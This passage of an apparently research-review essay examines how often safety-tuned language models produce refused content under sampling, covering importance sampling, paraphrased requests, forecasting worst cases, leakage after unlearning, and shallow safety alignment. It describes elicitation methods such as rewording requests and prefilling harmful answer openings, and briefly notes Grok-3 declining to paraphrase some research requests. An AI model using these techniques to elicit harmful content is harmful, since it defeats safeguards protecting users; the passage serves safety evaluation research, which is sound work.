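The published figures don't show which route is more common. If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, the first route would be more common, and truncation would remove many of the harmful answers. But the paper's appendix prints a refusal and a flagged answer from Llama-3.1-8B to the same request, and both begin with the word "I". A rule that left only "I" at the first step would allow both answers. The direct way to find out is to repeat the experiment with a given product's settings.

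### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to one request takes a lot of compute, and nearly all of them are refusals. Angell and colleagues' main contribution is an estimate that needs less compute. It uses importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. A researcher draws from a second distribution in which the event is common, then weights each draw by its probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the second.

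Suppose a model can give only three answers to some request, and two of them are harmful:

| Answer | Probability in the tested model | Probability in the second distribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not needed |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.000267 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

The true probability of a harmful answer is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. A hundred draws from the tested model would almost certainly contain no harmful answer. A hundred draws from the second distribution might contain 33 of A, 18 of B and 49 refusals. Refusals add zero to the sum, so the estimate is (33 × 0.000267 + 18 × 0.0001) / 100, or about 0.000106. This procedure typically has an error of about 12%, and direct sampling would need around 750,000 draws to match it.

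In general, with $k$ answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ drawn from the second distribution $q$, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $c$ is the request, $p$ gives probabilities in the tested model, and $h$ is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, $q$ came from a less safe variant of the same model. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every harmful answer that the tested model could write.

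An estimate that is right on average can still be unreliable in a single run. If the second distribution in the example gave B a probability of only 0.0005, B's weight would be 0.04. Most runs of 100 draws would miss B and give an estimate of about 0.00008. Roughly one run in 20 would include B once and give about 0.00048. The problem is worse with real answers, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and an answer may have hundreds of tokens.

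This is probably why the reported reduction in samples is so much smaller than in the toy case. Angell and colleagues found that their weighted estimates matched direct ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, so their smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion, were not checked against direct sampling. Both methods also used the same judge, so their agreement is not evidence that the judge was accurate.

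An outside test gave less favourable results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and compared its estimates with those from 10,000 direct samples. The estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harmful request. Their own method, which doesn't use a second distribution, was off by 14% to 26%.

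Liu and colleagues were testing a competing method, and their version of it may not have worked as intended. The second distribution is supposed to produce harmful answers more often than the tested model does, but in the first category only 2.3% of its answers were harmful, compared with 2.6% of the model's own. Even so, the largest of the three errors is a factor of about 2.3, which is tolerable for judging whether a probability is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

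### The same request in other words

The estimate that needs less computation let Angell and colleagues test how much an answer's probability depends on the exact wording of the request. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 paraphrases of each request, without asking for versions more likely to succeed. Grok-3 declined to paraphrase four requests, which left 309.

Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with whichever of the 25 versions made a harmful answer most likely. For the same request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability rose from 2 in 10,000 to 45%.

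Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, because chance probably pushed that estimate up. The researchers therefore also sampled directly, drawing 100 answers to each of 100 original requests and 100 to the worst paraphrase of each. Between the originals and the paraphrases, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A judge that errs once in 10,000 answers could account for only about one percentage point of any of these shares.

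The paraphrases weren't all exact equivalents. One published example, about getting a refund, leaves out the customer's stated wish to trick the shop, and a model might reasonably treat that as a different request. Such differences can't easily explain the largest shifts, but they may contribute to some of the smaller ones.

A model's probability of helping with a given harmful task therefore depends on how the request is phrased, so an upper bound of three in 10,000 for one phrasing does not limit the probability for another.

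### Forecasting from a small test

A deployed model receives far more requests than any test contains, and the test may miss the most dangerous phrasing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use a much smaller test to predict how bad the worst request in a large deployment would be. They start with each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the request produces the unwanted behaviour.

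The method looks only at the highest of these probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one request in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the worst one would expect to meet among $n$ requests. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggest that for many distributions

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$. On suitably transformed axes this is a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten highest values in the test and extend to larger $n$.

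Suppose that in a test the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. If it drops by another third with each further factor of ten, the worst request in 10,000 would have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who had seen nothing worse than 1 in 10,000 in testing would then expect some request in a deployment of 100,000 to elicit the refused answer about once in 60 tries.

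Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024 and their base models, with automatically generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the value for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the values.

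Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass, rather than the probability of harmful help in any wording. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the forecasts also covered a smaller deployment of at most 10,000 requests.

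Angell and colleagues propose using their estimates instead of the single sentence. They randomly divided 7,725 paraphrased requests, used 30% of them to predict the worst-case risk in the rest, and report that the predictions were close. The random split probably put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for requests on new subjects.

Neither test covers the case where users start asking for different things after release, which matters most to a developer. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion in deployment would mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude.

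### Frontier models and outside access

No one appears to have published a comparable count for a 2026 frontier model, with thousands of answers to each of a fixed set of refused requests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce excessively long output, a rare event, using only prompts and answers. Because the study used greedy decoding, the randomness in its results comes from varying the prompt, and the method would miss a refused answer that appears only under sampling.

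OpenAI has a method closer to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues (2026) use an unreleased model to replay past conversations and measure how often it misbehaves. This gives a rate over many different conversations, and a refused answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would rarely appear in any one of them. Eshra and colleagues point out that the simulation loses resolution when events are rare enough. Independent researchers would also struggle to repeat it on the same conversations, since OpenAI notes that laboratories usually can't share private ones with them.

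Importance sampling needs even more access. Computing the importance weights requires the tested model's probability for every token of an answer that a different model wrote, and the less safe variant in Angell and colleagues requires the network's own weights. Anyone can meet both conditions with an open model. With a closed model, the provider decides whether the interface returns token probabilities, and researchers need those probabilities for text the model didn't generate. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only the ability to prefill answers and read the resulting probabilities. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used token probabilities from Claude models for their main results.

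Direct sampling needs none of this, so an outsider with a large enough budget could send each of the 313 requests to a commercial model 10,000 times and judge the replies. This would test the whole product, including any filter that blocks harmful answers after the model writes them, so the count could be lower than the number of harmful answers the model wrote.

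## Whether facts a model was trained to forget can still be sampled

A model that refuses a question may still know the answer, and its developers rarely claim otherwise. Unlearning, by contrast, is further training meant to remove information the model used to give, such as a person's private details or passages from a copyrighted book. If the answer still turns up in samples, the unlearning appears to have failed, unless the model is only guessing.

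### How unlearning works

The surest way to remove information from a model is to retrain it from scratch on data that excludes that information. This costs too much for large models, so unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead. They use a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. Most methods minimise a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, and the retain loss is usually the ordinary next-token prediction loss.

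Gradient ascent uses the simplest forget loss, the log-probability of the forgotten answer $y$ to the question $x$:

$$\ell_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

This loss has no lower limit, so training can always gain by pushing the answer down further. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the answer's probability with its probability under the model before unlearning, $\pi_0$:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

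If $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, training pushes the answer's log-probability down with strength $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The push starts at 1, the same as in gradient ascent, and weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.5, an answer that has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability gets only 18% of the initial push.

Researchers often test these methods on TOFU, which the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes as a controlled setting built on imaginary authors. It has 200 author profiles with 20 questions each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the profiles, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them (the forget set). Because the authors are imaginary, the model can't have learned about them in pretraining. A retrained model also takes little compute to make, because it only requires repeating the fine-tuning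 without the forget set.

### The first sampling experiments

In October 2024, Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had lost the information, but for 38% of the questions the upper confidence bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. With 1,024 samples, their usual number, the bound passes 10% only when at least about 80 of them contain the keyword, so the result reflects frequent correct answers and not just the uncertainty of a small test.

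They also tested gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. They scored each answer with ROUGE-L, which measures how much its wording overlaps with the true answer on a scale from 0 to 1. For gradient ascent and gradient difference (gradient ascent plus a retain loss), the average score was about 0.3 under both sampling and greedy decoding. Sampling therefore did not increase average leakage for these two methods, but some samples came much closer to the true answer than others.

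ROUGE-L is a poor measure of whether a model has revealed a fact it was trained to forget. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented author who writes historical fiction. An answer that said "fantasy" instead, in a sentence otherwise like the true one, scored 0.8 out of 1.

### Making the answers less varied

Scholten and colleagues proposed a remedy based on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities and is zero when one token has all of them. Their loss lowers entropy on the forget set, so nearly every sample resembles the greedy answer. A small opposing term keeps answers on the retain set varied. They also set the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in an answer exceeds 0.9. In their tests, stronger versions of the loss brought the variation in leakage close to zero. The method depends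 on the greedy answer being wrong, because if it is right, lowering entropy makes the leak more reliable.

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this reduces diversity, whereas good unlearning should keep answers varied without the model ever sampling the sensitive tokens. Scholten and colleagues had already partly answered this by showing that, on questions about real authors and world facts, the opposing term raised diversity above that of plain NPO. Model utility changed little in most settings, although in one it fell from 0.503 to 0.469. The objection is stronger for the questions the model was trained to forget. A model that had never seen the answers would probably vary its guesses across samples, so a model that repeats one wrong answer doesn't behave as if it had never learned the right one.

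Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested the entropy loss and found more leakage than with plain NPO: 24.6% of samples contained correct answers, compared with 20.6%. This wasn't a fair test of the original method, because their version had no opposing term for the retain set and used a tenth of Scholten and colleagues' learning rate. The resulting model also did worse under greedy decoding, so it had probably forgotten less to begin with.

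### How leakage grows with the number of samples

The metric in *Leak@k* is the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ samples:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

Here $S_j$ measures how much of the forgotten answer appears in sample $j$. If the score can only be 0 or 1, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the $k$ samples leaks. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) had already defined a similar quantity for text that a model reproduces word for word.

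Reisizadeh and colleagues draw $n=200$ samples per question and average over every possible selection of $k$ of them. If $c$ of the 200 leak, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Two leaks in 200 samples give 1% for $k=1$, 54% for $k=64$ and 87% for $k=128$.

In their main experiment, they asked Llama-3.2-1B the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% forget set and sampled answers at temperature 1 without top-p truncation. A classifier judged whether each answer implied the true one. BLUR-NPO and LoUK in the table are newer unlearning methods.

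| Model | Correct under greedy decoding | Correct in a single sample | Correct at least once in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 8.3% | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 29.5% | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | not reported | 4.9% | 60.2% |

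NPO's leak rates under greedy decoding and single sampling are close because two changes cancel out. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the questions by whether the greedy answer leaked. Sampled answers leaked 10.7% of the time on questions where the greedy answer had not, and only 62.4% of the time on questions where it had. An average therefore hides the questions that look safe under greedy decoding but can leak under sampling.

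The top-p setting affected leakage more than temperature did. At a top-p of 0.2, where sampling is close to greedy decoding, leakage on TOFU stayed almost flat as $k$ grew, even at temperature 1. With no top-p truncation, leakage grew with $k$ even at a temperature of 0.2.

The MUSE-News benchmark contains questions about BBC articles, and the score is the share of the true answer's wording that appears in the output. A Llama-2-7B model trained with NPO to forget scored 0.23 with one sample and 0.94 with 128.

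### Could the correct answers be guesses?

The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it gives a correct answer at least once in 128 samples for 62.2% of the questions. Some questions are easy to guess, such as those about an author's genre, and the classifier presumably marks some wrong answers as correct. Both would raise the unlearned models' rates too, so only leakage above the retrained model's rate is evidence that information remains.

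Most of NPO's apparent leakage disappears when it is compared with the retrained model. NPO exceeds that model by 10.7 percentage points under greedy decoding, 3.7 in a single sample and 12.3 in 128 samples. NPO did leave information behind, but greedy decoding already showed that. Its rise from 20.6% to 74.5% looks much like that of a model that can only guess.

BLUR-NPO gives correct answers less often under sampling than the retrained model does. LoUK comes close to the retrained model at 128 samples but is far below it at one. A model that had truly forgotten should match the retrained model at any number of samples. Falling below it can reveal the forgotten fact, because a plausible answer that a model avoids unusually strongly may be the true one. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of leak in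 multiple-choice tests of methods that train directly against the true answers.

Answers that are hard to guess provide better evidence. One TOFU question gives an author's birthplace and date of birth and asks for the author's full name, which is Moshe Ben-David. With a low top-p setting, the NPO model answered "Amos Golan", as the retrained model did. Without truncation, at least one of the NPO model's 128 samples contained the true name, while the most revealing of the retrained model's 128 samples was still "Amos Golan". One example can't show how often this happens, but making this comparison for every question would be more informative than the averages.

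Even a specific correct answer may not show that a model has retained a fact. One MUSE question asks which number will replace 666 on a Polish bus route to the town of Hel, and the retrained model produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples. Multiple-choice answers are even weaker evidence. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about hazardous biology rose with $k$ for one method, but a model guessing at random among four options will be right at least once in eight tries 90% of the time.

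When no retrained model exists, researchers can also score the same outputs against a wrong answer. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) did this for models that read images as well as text. Under a lenient scoring rule, with the answer options left out of the prompt, an untrained model scored 0.87 against the correct letter and 0.84 against a wrong one, so a high score was not evidence that a model knew the answer. On TOFU, the same check would count how often a model gives an author's genre as "psychology" when the true answer is "leadership".

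### One sensitive token makes the next more likely

Reisizadeh and colleagues use a question about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50, to explain leakage under sampling. After "£", the unlearned model gave "4" a probability of only 18%, but once the amount had started correctly, it gave later parts of it probabilities of 64% and 86%.

NPO's formula allows for this outcome. It applies the same push to every token in an answer, with a strength that depends on the probability of the whole answer. If training reduces the first sensitive token from 90% to 0.9% and leaves the others alone, the whole answer falls to a hundredth of its old probability, and the push on every token drops to 18% of its original strength. The later tokens can then keep most of their probability. Whether this happened in the experiments is untested.

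The example provides limited evidence. Its averages come from two leaking samples, and selecting samples that ended in the right price favours contexts in which that price was likely. The researchers also give no corresponding figures for the retrained model, which might be fairly confident after "£4" too.

### Why a leak means something different after a refusal

When a model trained to forget a fact still produces it in some samples, the model may have remembered the fact or guessed it. Researchers have to rule out guessing before they can conclude that the model didn't forget. This distinction doesn't matter when a refusing model gives dangerous instructions in 1 of 10,000 samples, because the instructions are harmful whether the model remembered them or worked them out.

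Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would restrict the term "machine unlearning" to methods that make a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely defined forget set. They classify training a model to say "I don't know" as refusal, and lowering an answer's probability as suppression. They add that less leakage isn't always better, since a retrained model may still give partly correct answers. By this standard, NPO has not removed knowledge of TOFU's fictitious authors, and neither has a method that makes correct answers rarer than they would be in a model that never learned about them. Many developers only want correct answers to be rare, and that may be enough for them, but they should then describe the result as suppression.

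### Methods that reduce leakage under sampling

*Leak@k* also introduces a training method called RULE. It samples 20 answers to each forget question, adds the leaking ones to the forget set, trains against them, and repeats this three times. On TOFU, the share of single samples that were correct fell to 0.1%, and 4.1% of questions had at least one correct answer in 128 samples. Performance on the retain set did not drop. But the TOFU test used the same questions and classifier as the training. On MUSE, where the training and test questions did not overlap, leak@128 fell only from 0.79 to 0.68, and the single-sample score rose from 0.12 to 0.15.

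Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues propose partial model collapse, a method that never trains on the text to be forgotten. It samples several answers from the model, chooses one with a preference for those least like the original model's answer, and trains the model on it. Repeating this concentrates probability on answers that don't contain the information. In the *Leak@k* tests, the information leaked in 1.0% of single samples, and in at least one of 128 samples for 14.9% of questions. The model's score on the retain set fell from 0.369 to 0.235. On three other models, Scholten and colleagues report a better trade-off than existing methods achieve, so this drop may depend on the settings.

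In September 2026 the group behind *Leak@k* published another method, PARS, in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). PARS trains small decoders to read forgotten text from the model's hidden states, and trains the model to make those decoders fail. Leak@64 on TOFU was 84.3% for the original model, 75.9% for NPO and 73.7% for PARS. On MUSE it fell from 96.4% to 80.6%. The paper's introduction gives the TOFU reduction as 82.7%, but the figures in its results table work out to about 13%. In the 2025 experiments, with the same benchmark and model, the retrained model's leak@64 was 56.5%, about 17 points below PARS.

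Across several unlearning methods, decoders recovered forgotten answers that the models' own outputs no longer contained. For example, when asked in what year a television presenter had hosted a stag party, an NPO-trained model answered 2004, but a decoder attached to one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such traces, too, against a retrained model.

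Reisizadeh and colleagues do not list a retrained model among those they probed. They fitted each decoder to 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the rest. Since TOFU has 20 questions about each author, a decoder could have learned some facts about an author from the training questions and used them to answer the others. If decoders did as well on a retrained model, the recovered answers would not show that unlearning had left anything behind.

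## Where in an answer safety training changes the probabilities

In the driving-test example, the unlearned model gave the first digit of the price a low probability and the later digits a high one. Qi and colleagues had found a similar pattern in refusals in June 2024. Safety training mostly affected the first few tokens of an answer, and they called this shallow safety alignment.

### Comparing two models at each token

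Qi and colleagues used per-token KL divergence, which compares the tuned and base models' next-token probabilities at each position of the same text.

Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, "I", which opens a refusal, and "Step", which opens the harmful answer. The base model gives them 30% and 70%, and the tuned model gives them 99% and 1%. The divergence at this position is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.30} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.70} \approx 1.18 - 0.04 = 1.14$$

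The divergence barely changes when an already rare harmful token becomes rarer. If the tuned model gave "Step" a probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, harmful openings would be 100 times rarer, but the divergence would rise only from 1.14 to 1.20. The divergence weights each token by its probability in the tuned model, so a token that has almost disappeared adds almost nothing. Per-token KL can therefore show where in an answer the probabilities changed, but measuring how often the answer appears still requires sampling.

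### The first few tokens of Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues took their requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Because the tuned models would rarely write harmful answers, Qi and colleagues generated an answer to each request with a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused. They computed the divergence between Meta's Llama-2-7B and its tuned version, and between Google's Gemma-7B and its tuned version. For both pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

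Earlier work by Lin and colleagues, which Qi and colleagues cite, found a similar decline in tests that did not focus on safety, with tuned and base models growing more alike as an answer got longer. Harmful requests differ in how the tuned models begin their answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

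### A base model given the opening of a refusal

If safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer, then starting a base model's answer with the first words of a refusal should have much of the same effect. Qi and colleagues tested this by having base models continue from such openings. A GPT-4 judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Opening words supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
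|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Two other refusal openings gave rates of 16.4% and 5.4% for the base Llama, and 8.7% and 2.7% for the base Gemma. The tuned Llama had a rate of 0% with or without an opening. The tuned Gemma had a rate of 0% with any of the openings and 2.1% without one. The base Gemma's rate with "I apologize, but I cannot" was slightly lower than that 2.1%.

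"I apologize" can introduce many things, including an answer, but adding "but I cannot" leaves few natural continuations other than a refusal. A base model was presumably trained on many documents in which someone writes "I cannot" and then doesn't do the thing, so it can continue that pattern without safety training.

This test would count a base model's answer as harmless if it went off the subject or scored 4, so a harmless answer is not necessarily a refusal. Qi and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6. This top-p setting removes every other first token whenever a tuned model gives "I" a probability above 60%. The rates in the table therefore describe typical answers and can't rule out the rare harmful ones that Angell and colleagues counted.

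The test shows that an opening is enough to make a base model mostly harmless. It doesn't rule out other differences between the tuned and base models, which is why the token-by-token comparison matters. The reverse case also suggests that the start of an answer has a large effect, since the tuned models produced harmful content in more than half of the cases where part of a harmful answer was already present.

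### Why training rarely reaches the later tokens

Qi and colleagues argue that neither of the usual kinds of training shows a model what to do after a harmful opening. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people don't naturally write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Reward training scores only the model's own answers, so a model that starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts gets about ten chances to learn how to stop over 100,000 attempts.

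"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" describes the tuned models as using most of a KL "budget" on the first few tokens. The phrase recalls the KL penalty in RLHF, but that penalty can't explain the pattern, because it counts only text that the model itself produces. Suppose the tuned model starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and at some later token of that answer it differs from the base model by 3. This difference adds only 0.0003 to the average penalty. Changing the later tokens would therefore barely raise the penalty, but training has little opportunity to change them because the model rarely produces them.

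Harm scoring can also keep a model from learning to turn back partway through an answer. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that training against a harm score changes the probabilities at a position only to the extent that the token chosen there affects the expected harm of the whole answer. Suppose the second sentence of an answer already contains dangerous instructions, and the scorer will give the answer the worst mark whatever follows. The gradient at every later position is then zero, so the model learns nothing about turning back even if it produces such answers often. In the earlier calculation of ideal training, nearly all the suppression fell on the later tokens, but that calculation assumed that turning back would earn as much reward as a plain refusal.

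The first argument doesn't explain shallow alignment under DPO, because DPO's training pairs can include a complete harmful answer as the rejected example. DPO can therefore train on the later tokens of harmful text, even if the model would rarely write them.

### Predictable tokens teach little

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It starts from autoregressive consistency, their term for the tendency of a model that predicts one token at a time to continue whatever kind of text it has begun. Their formal definition is stricter and requires that, for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position after which the base model gives every actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They assume this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in safety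 training data.

The next step concerns the softmax. Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each token in the example answer. If the model currently gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the gradient on that token's raw score $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial u} = 1 - p$$

If the base model gives "I" a probability of 3% at the start of its answer to a harmful request, training pushes the score of "I" up with a strength of 0.97. A few tokens later, after "I cannot fulfill your", the model might already give "request" a probability of 99%. That leaves little to correct, so training pushes its score up with a strength of only 0.01. Training also pushes down the scores of all the other tokens, by a total of 0.01.

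These pushes on the scores determine how much the network's weights change. If the scores are about equally sensitive to the weights at both positions, the first token changes the weights roughly 100 times as much as the later one. Lyu and colleagues show that the same limit applies to DPO at the start of training, because the later tokens of the harmful answer are predictable too. They extend the argument to many steps. After a small update, the later tokens are still predictable, so the next update also changes their probabilities little.

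Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption by measuring the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to successive tokens in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. The strict assumption requires values close to 1, so Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements support only a "soft" version. They argue that 0.5 is still high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do equally well.

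That is a fair description of language, but it weakens the gradient argument considerably. An average probability of 0.5 means an average push of 0.5, half the largest possible. One of the Llama-2 refusals that Qi and colleagues quote runs to 325 tokens. If its first five tokens each received a push of 1 and the other 320 each received 0.5, the later tokens would account for 160 of a total push of 165. Pushes from different tokens can cancel, so this total would not be the actual change in the weights, but without cancellation the later part of the refusal would dominate.

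The conclusion could still hold if the effects of different training examples cancel out. Suppose half of the training refusals continue with "request" and half with "instructions", and the base model already gives each word 50%. Every example pushes its own word up by 0.5 and the other word down by 0.5, so the average push is zero even though neither word is predictable. The conclusion then depends on whether the base model continues refusals in the same proportions as the training examples. This is plausible because the base models mostly continued without harm in the refusal-opening test, but the test doesn't show how closely their wording matched the training examples.

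The many-step proof also requires a smaller learning rate the more steps the training takes. This limits how far the weights can move in total, and therefore how much the opening of the answer can change. The theorem is therefore better support for a tendency toward shallow changes early in training than for the claim that a complete training run must end up shallow.

### Predictability or position?

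Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that safety training changes the probabilities of early tokens more because of their position. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that affect it receive gradients from many terms of the training loss. A late token affects few other predictions, and they argue that its training signal also weakens as it passes through longer chains of computation.

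The two explanations predict different results when a late token is hard to guess. Researchers could test them by putting a random code word at position 50 of every training refusal. If predictability is what matters, the code word should produce large gradients and the model should learn it quickly, whereas learning should be slow if position matters instead. Developers can already change the probabilities of later tokens by training on examples that switch to a refusal after a harmful opening, which fits the predictability explanation better.

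Evidence from diffusion language models also suggests that the amount of the harmful answer already present matters more than the next token's position in the answer. These models start with a blank answer and can fill in its tokens in different orders. *A2D* (2025) measured the divergence between tuned and base versions of two such models, LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5. The divergence was high in the earliest steps and fell quickly, whichever order the models used.

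The decline can appear even when the same model is compared under two different prompts. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 harmful answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. They then used a symmetric form of KL divergence to measure how much adding a safety instruction to the prompt changed the model's next-token probabilities along those answers. The difference peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after position 30.

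The two copies had the same training, so gradients can't explain why they grew more alike. The harmful text in the context apparently made the same continuation likely in both, even though one copy also had an instruction to be safe. This result comes from one very small model, but if it holds more widely, part of the decline that researchers attribute to shallow training happens because a long text narrows what can follow it.

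### What the pattern implies for the two questions

When safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer, the tuned model is unlikely to start a harmful answer, but its later probabilities stay close to the base model's. A tester who sampled its answers would correctly report that harmful ones are very rare. But if a harmful answer had already begun, the model would continue it about as often as the base model would.

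A low divergence later in the answer doesn't show that the tuned model will continue a harmful answer as the base model would, because small differences can add up over many tokens. If the tuned model had a 5% chance of breaking off at each token and the base model had a 0.1% chance, the divergence would be only about 0.15 per token. Over 50 tokens, though, the tuned model would break off in about 92% of cases and the base model in about 5%. Researchers therefore also need to let the model continue and record what it does, as Qi and colleagues did.

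### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Shallow alignment still appears in some recent measurements, but it isn't a fixed property of safety-tuned models. On Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024, Bach and colleagues found that the divergence between the tuned and base versions fell from about 1.8 early in the answer to about 0.5 later. The decline has the same shape as in the 2024 result, but the later divergence is still well above zero. If the first five tokens had a divergence of 1.8 each and the next 95 had 0.5 each, the totals would be 9 and 47.5, so most of the total change would come after the opening, even though the opening changed most per token.

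Much of that later change may have nothing to do with safety. Bach and colleagues looked for tokens that the base model favours more than the tuned model does, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. However, they compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with the tuned model of Llama 3, so differences between the two releases may have contributed. *EOPSA* (2026) reports a similar pattern between a model in safety training and the teacher model it learns from. Tokens that signalled risk, intent or a change of direction made up 29.0% of the tokens where the two models diverged, and accounted for 48.3% of the KL divergence. More than half of the divergence came from function words and other stylistic tokens.

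The base models have changed as well. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested base models on 200 harmful requests and found that Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5% of them before any instruction tuning. A LLaMA base model refused 47.5% and a Ministral one 29.5%. Developers may now filter pretraining data for safety or include examples of safe behaviour in it. If tuning raises the rate of opening with a refusal to 100%, the divergence at the choice of whether to refuse is only about 0.025 for a base model that started at 97.5%, compared with about 1.22 for one that started at 29.5%. A small divergence at the opening could therefore mean that pretraining had already made refusal likely, and comparing the tuned model with its base would miss that part of the suppression.

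DPO may change probabilities further into an answer than the gradient argument suggests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers fell. Unlike KL divergence, this measure keeps growing as a token becomes less likely. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop across three models was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the paper's own staged method. If these are natural logarithms, even standard DPO made a typical token in that range about 27 times less likely.

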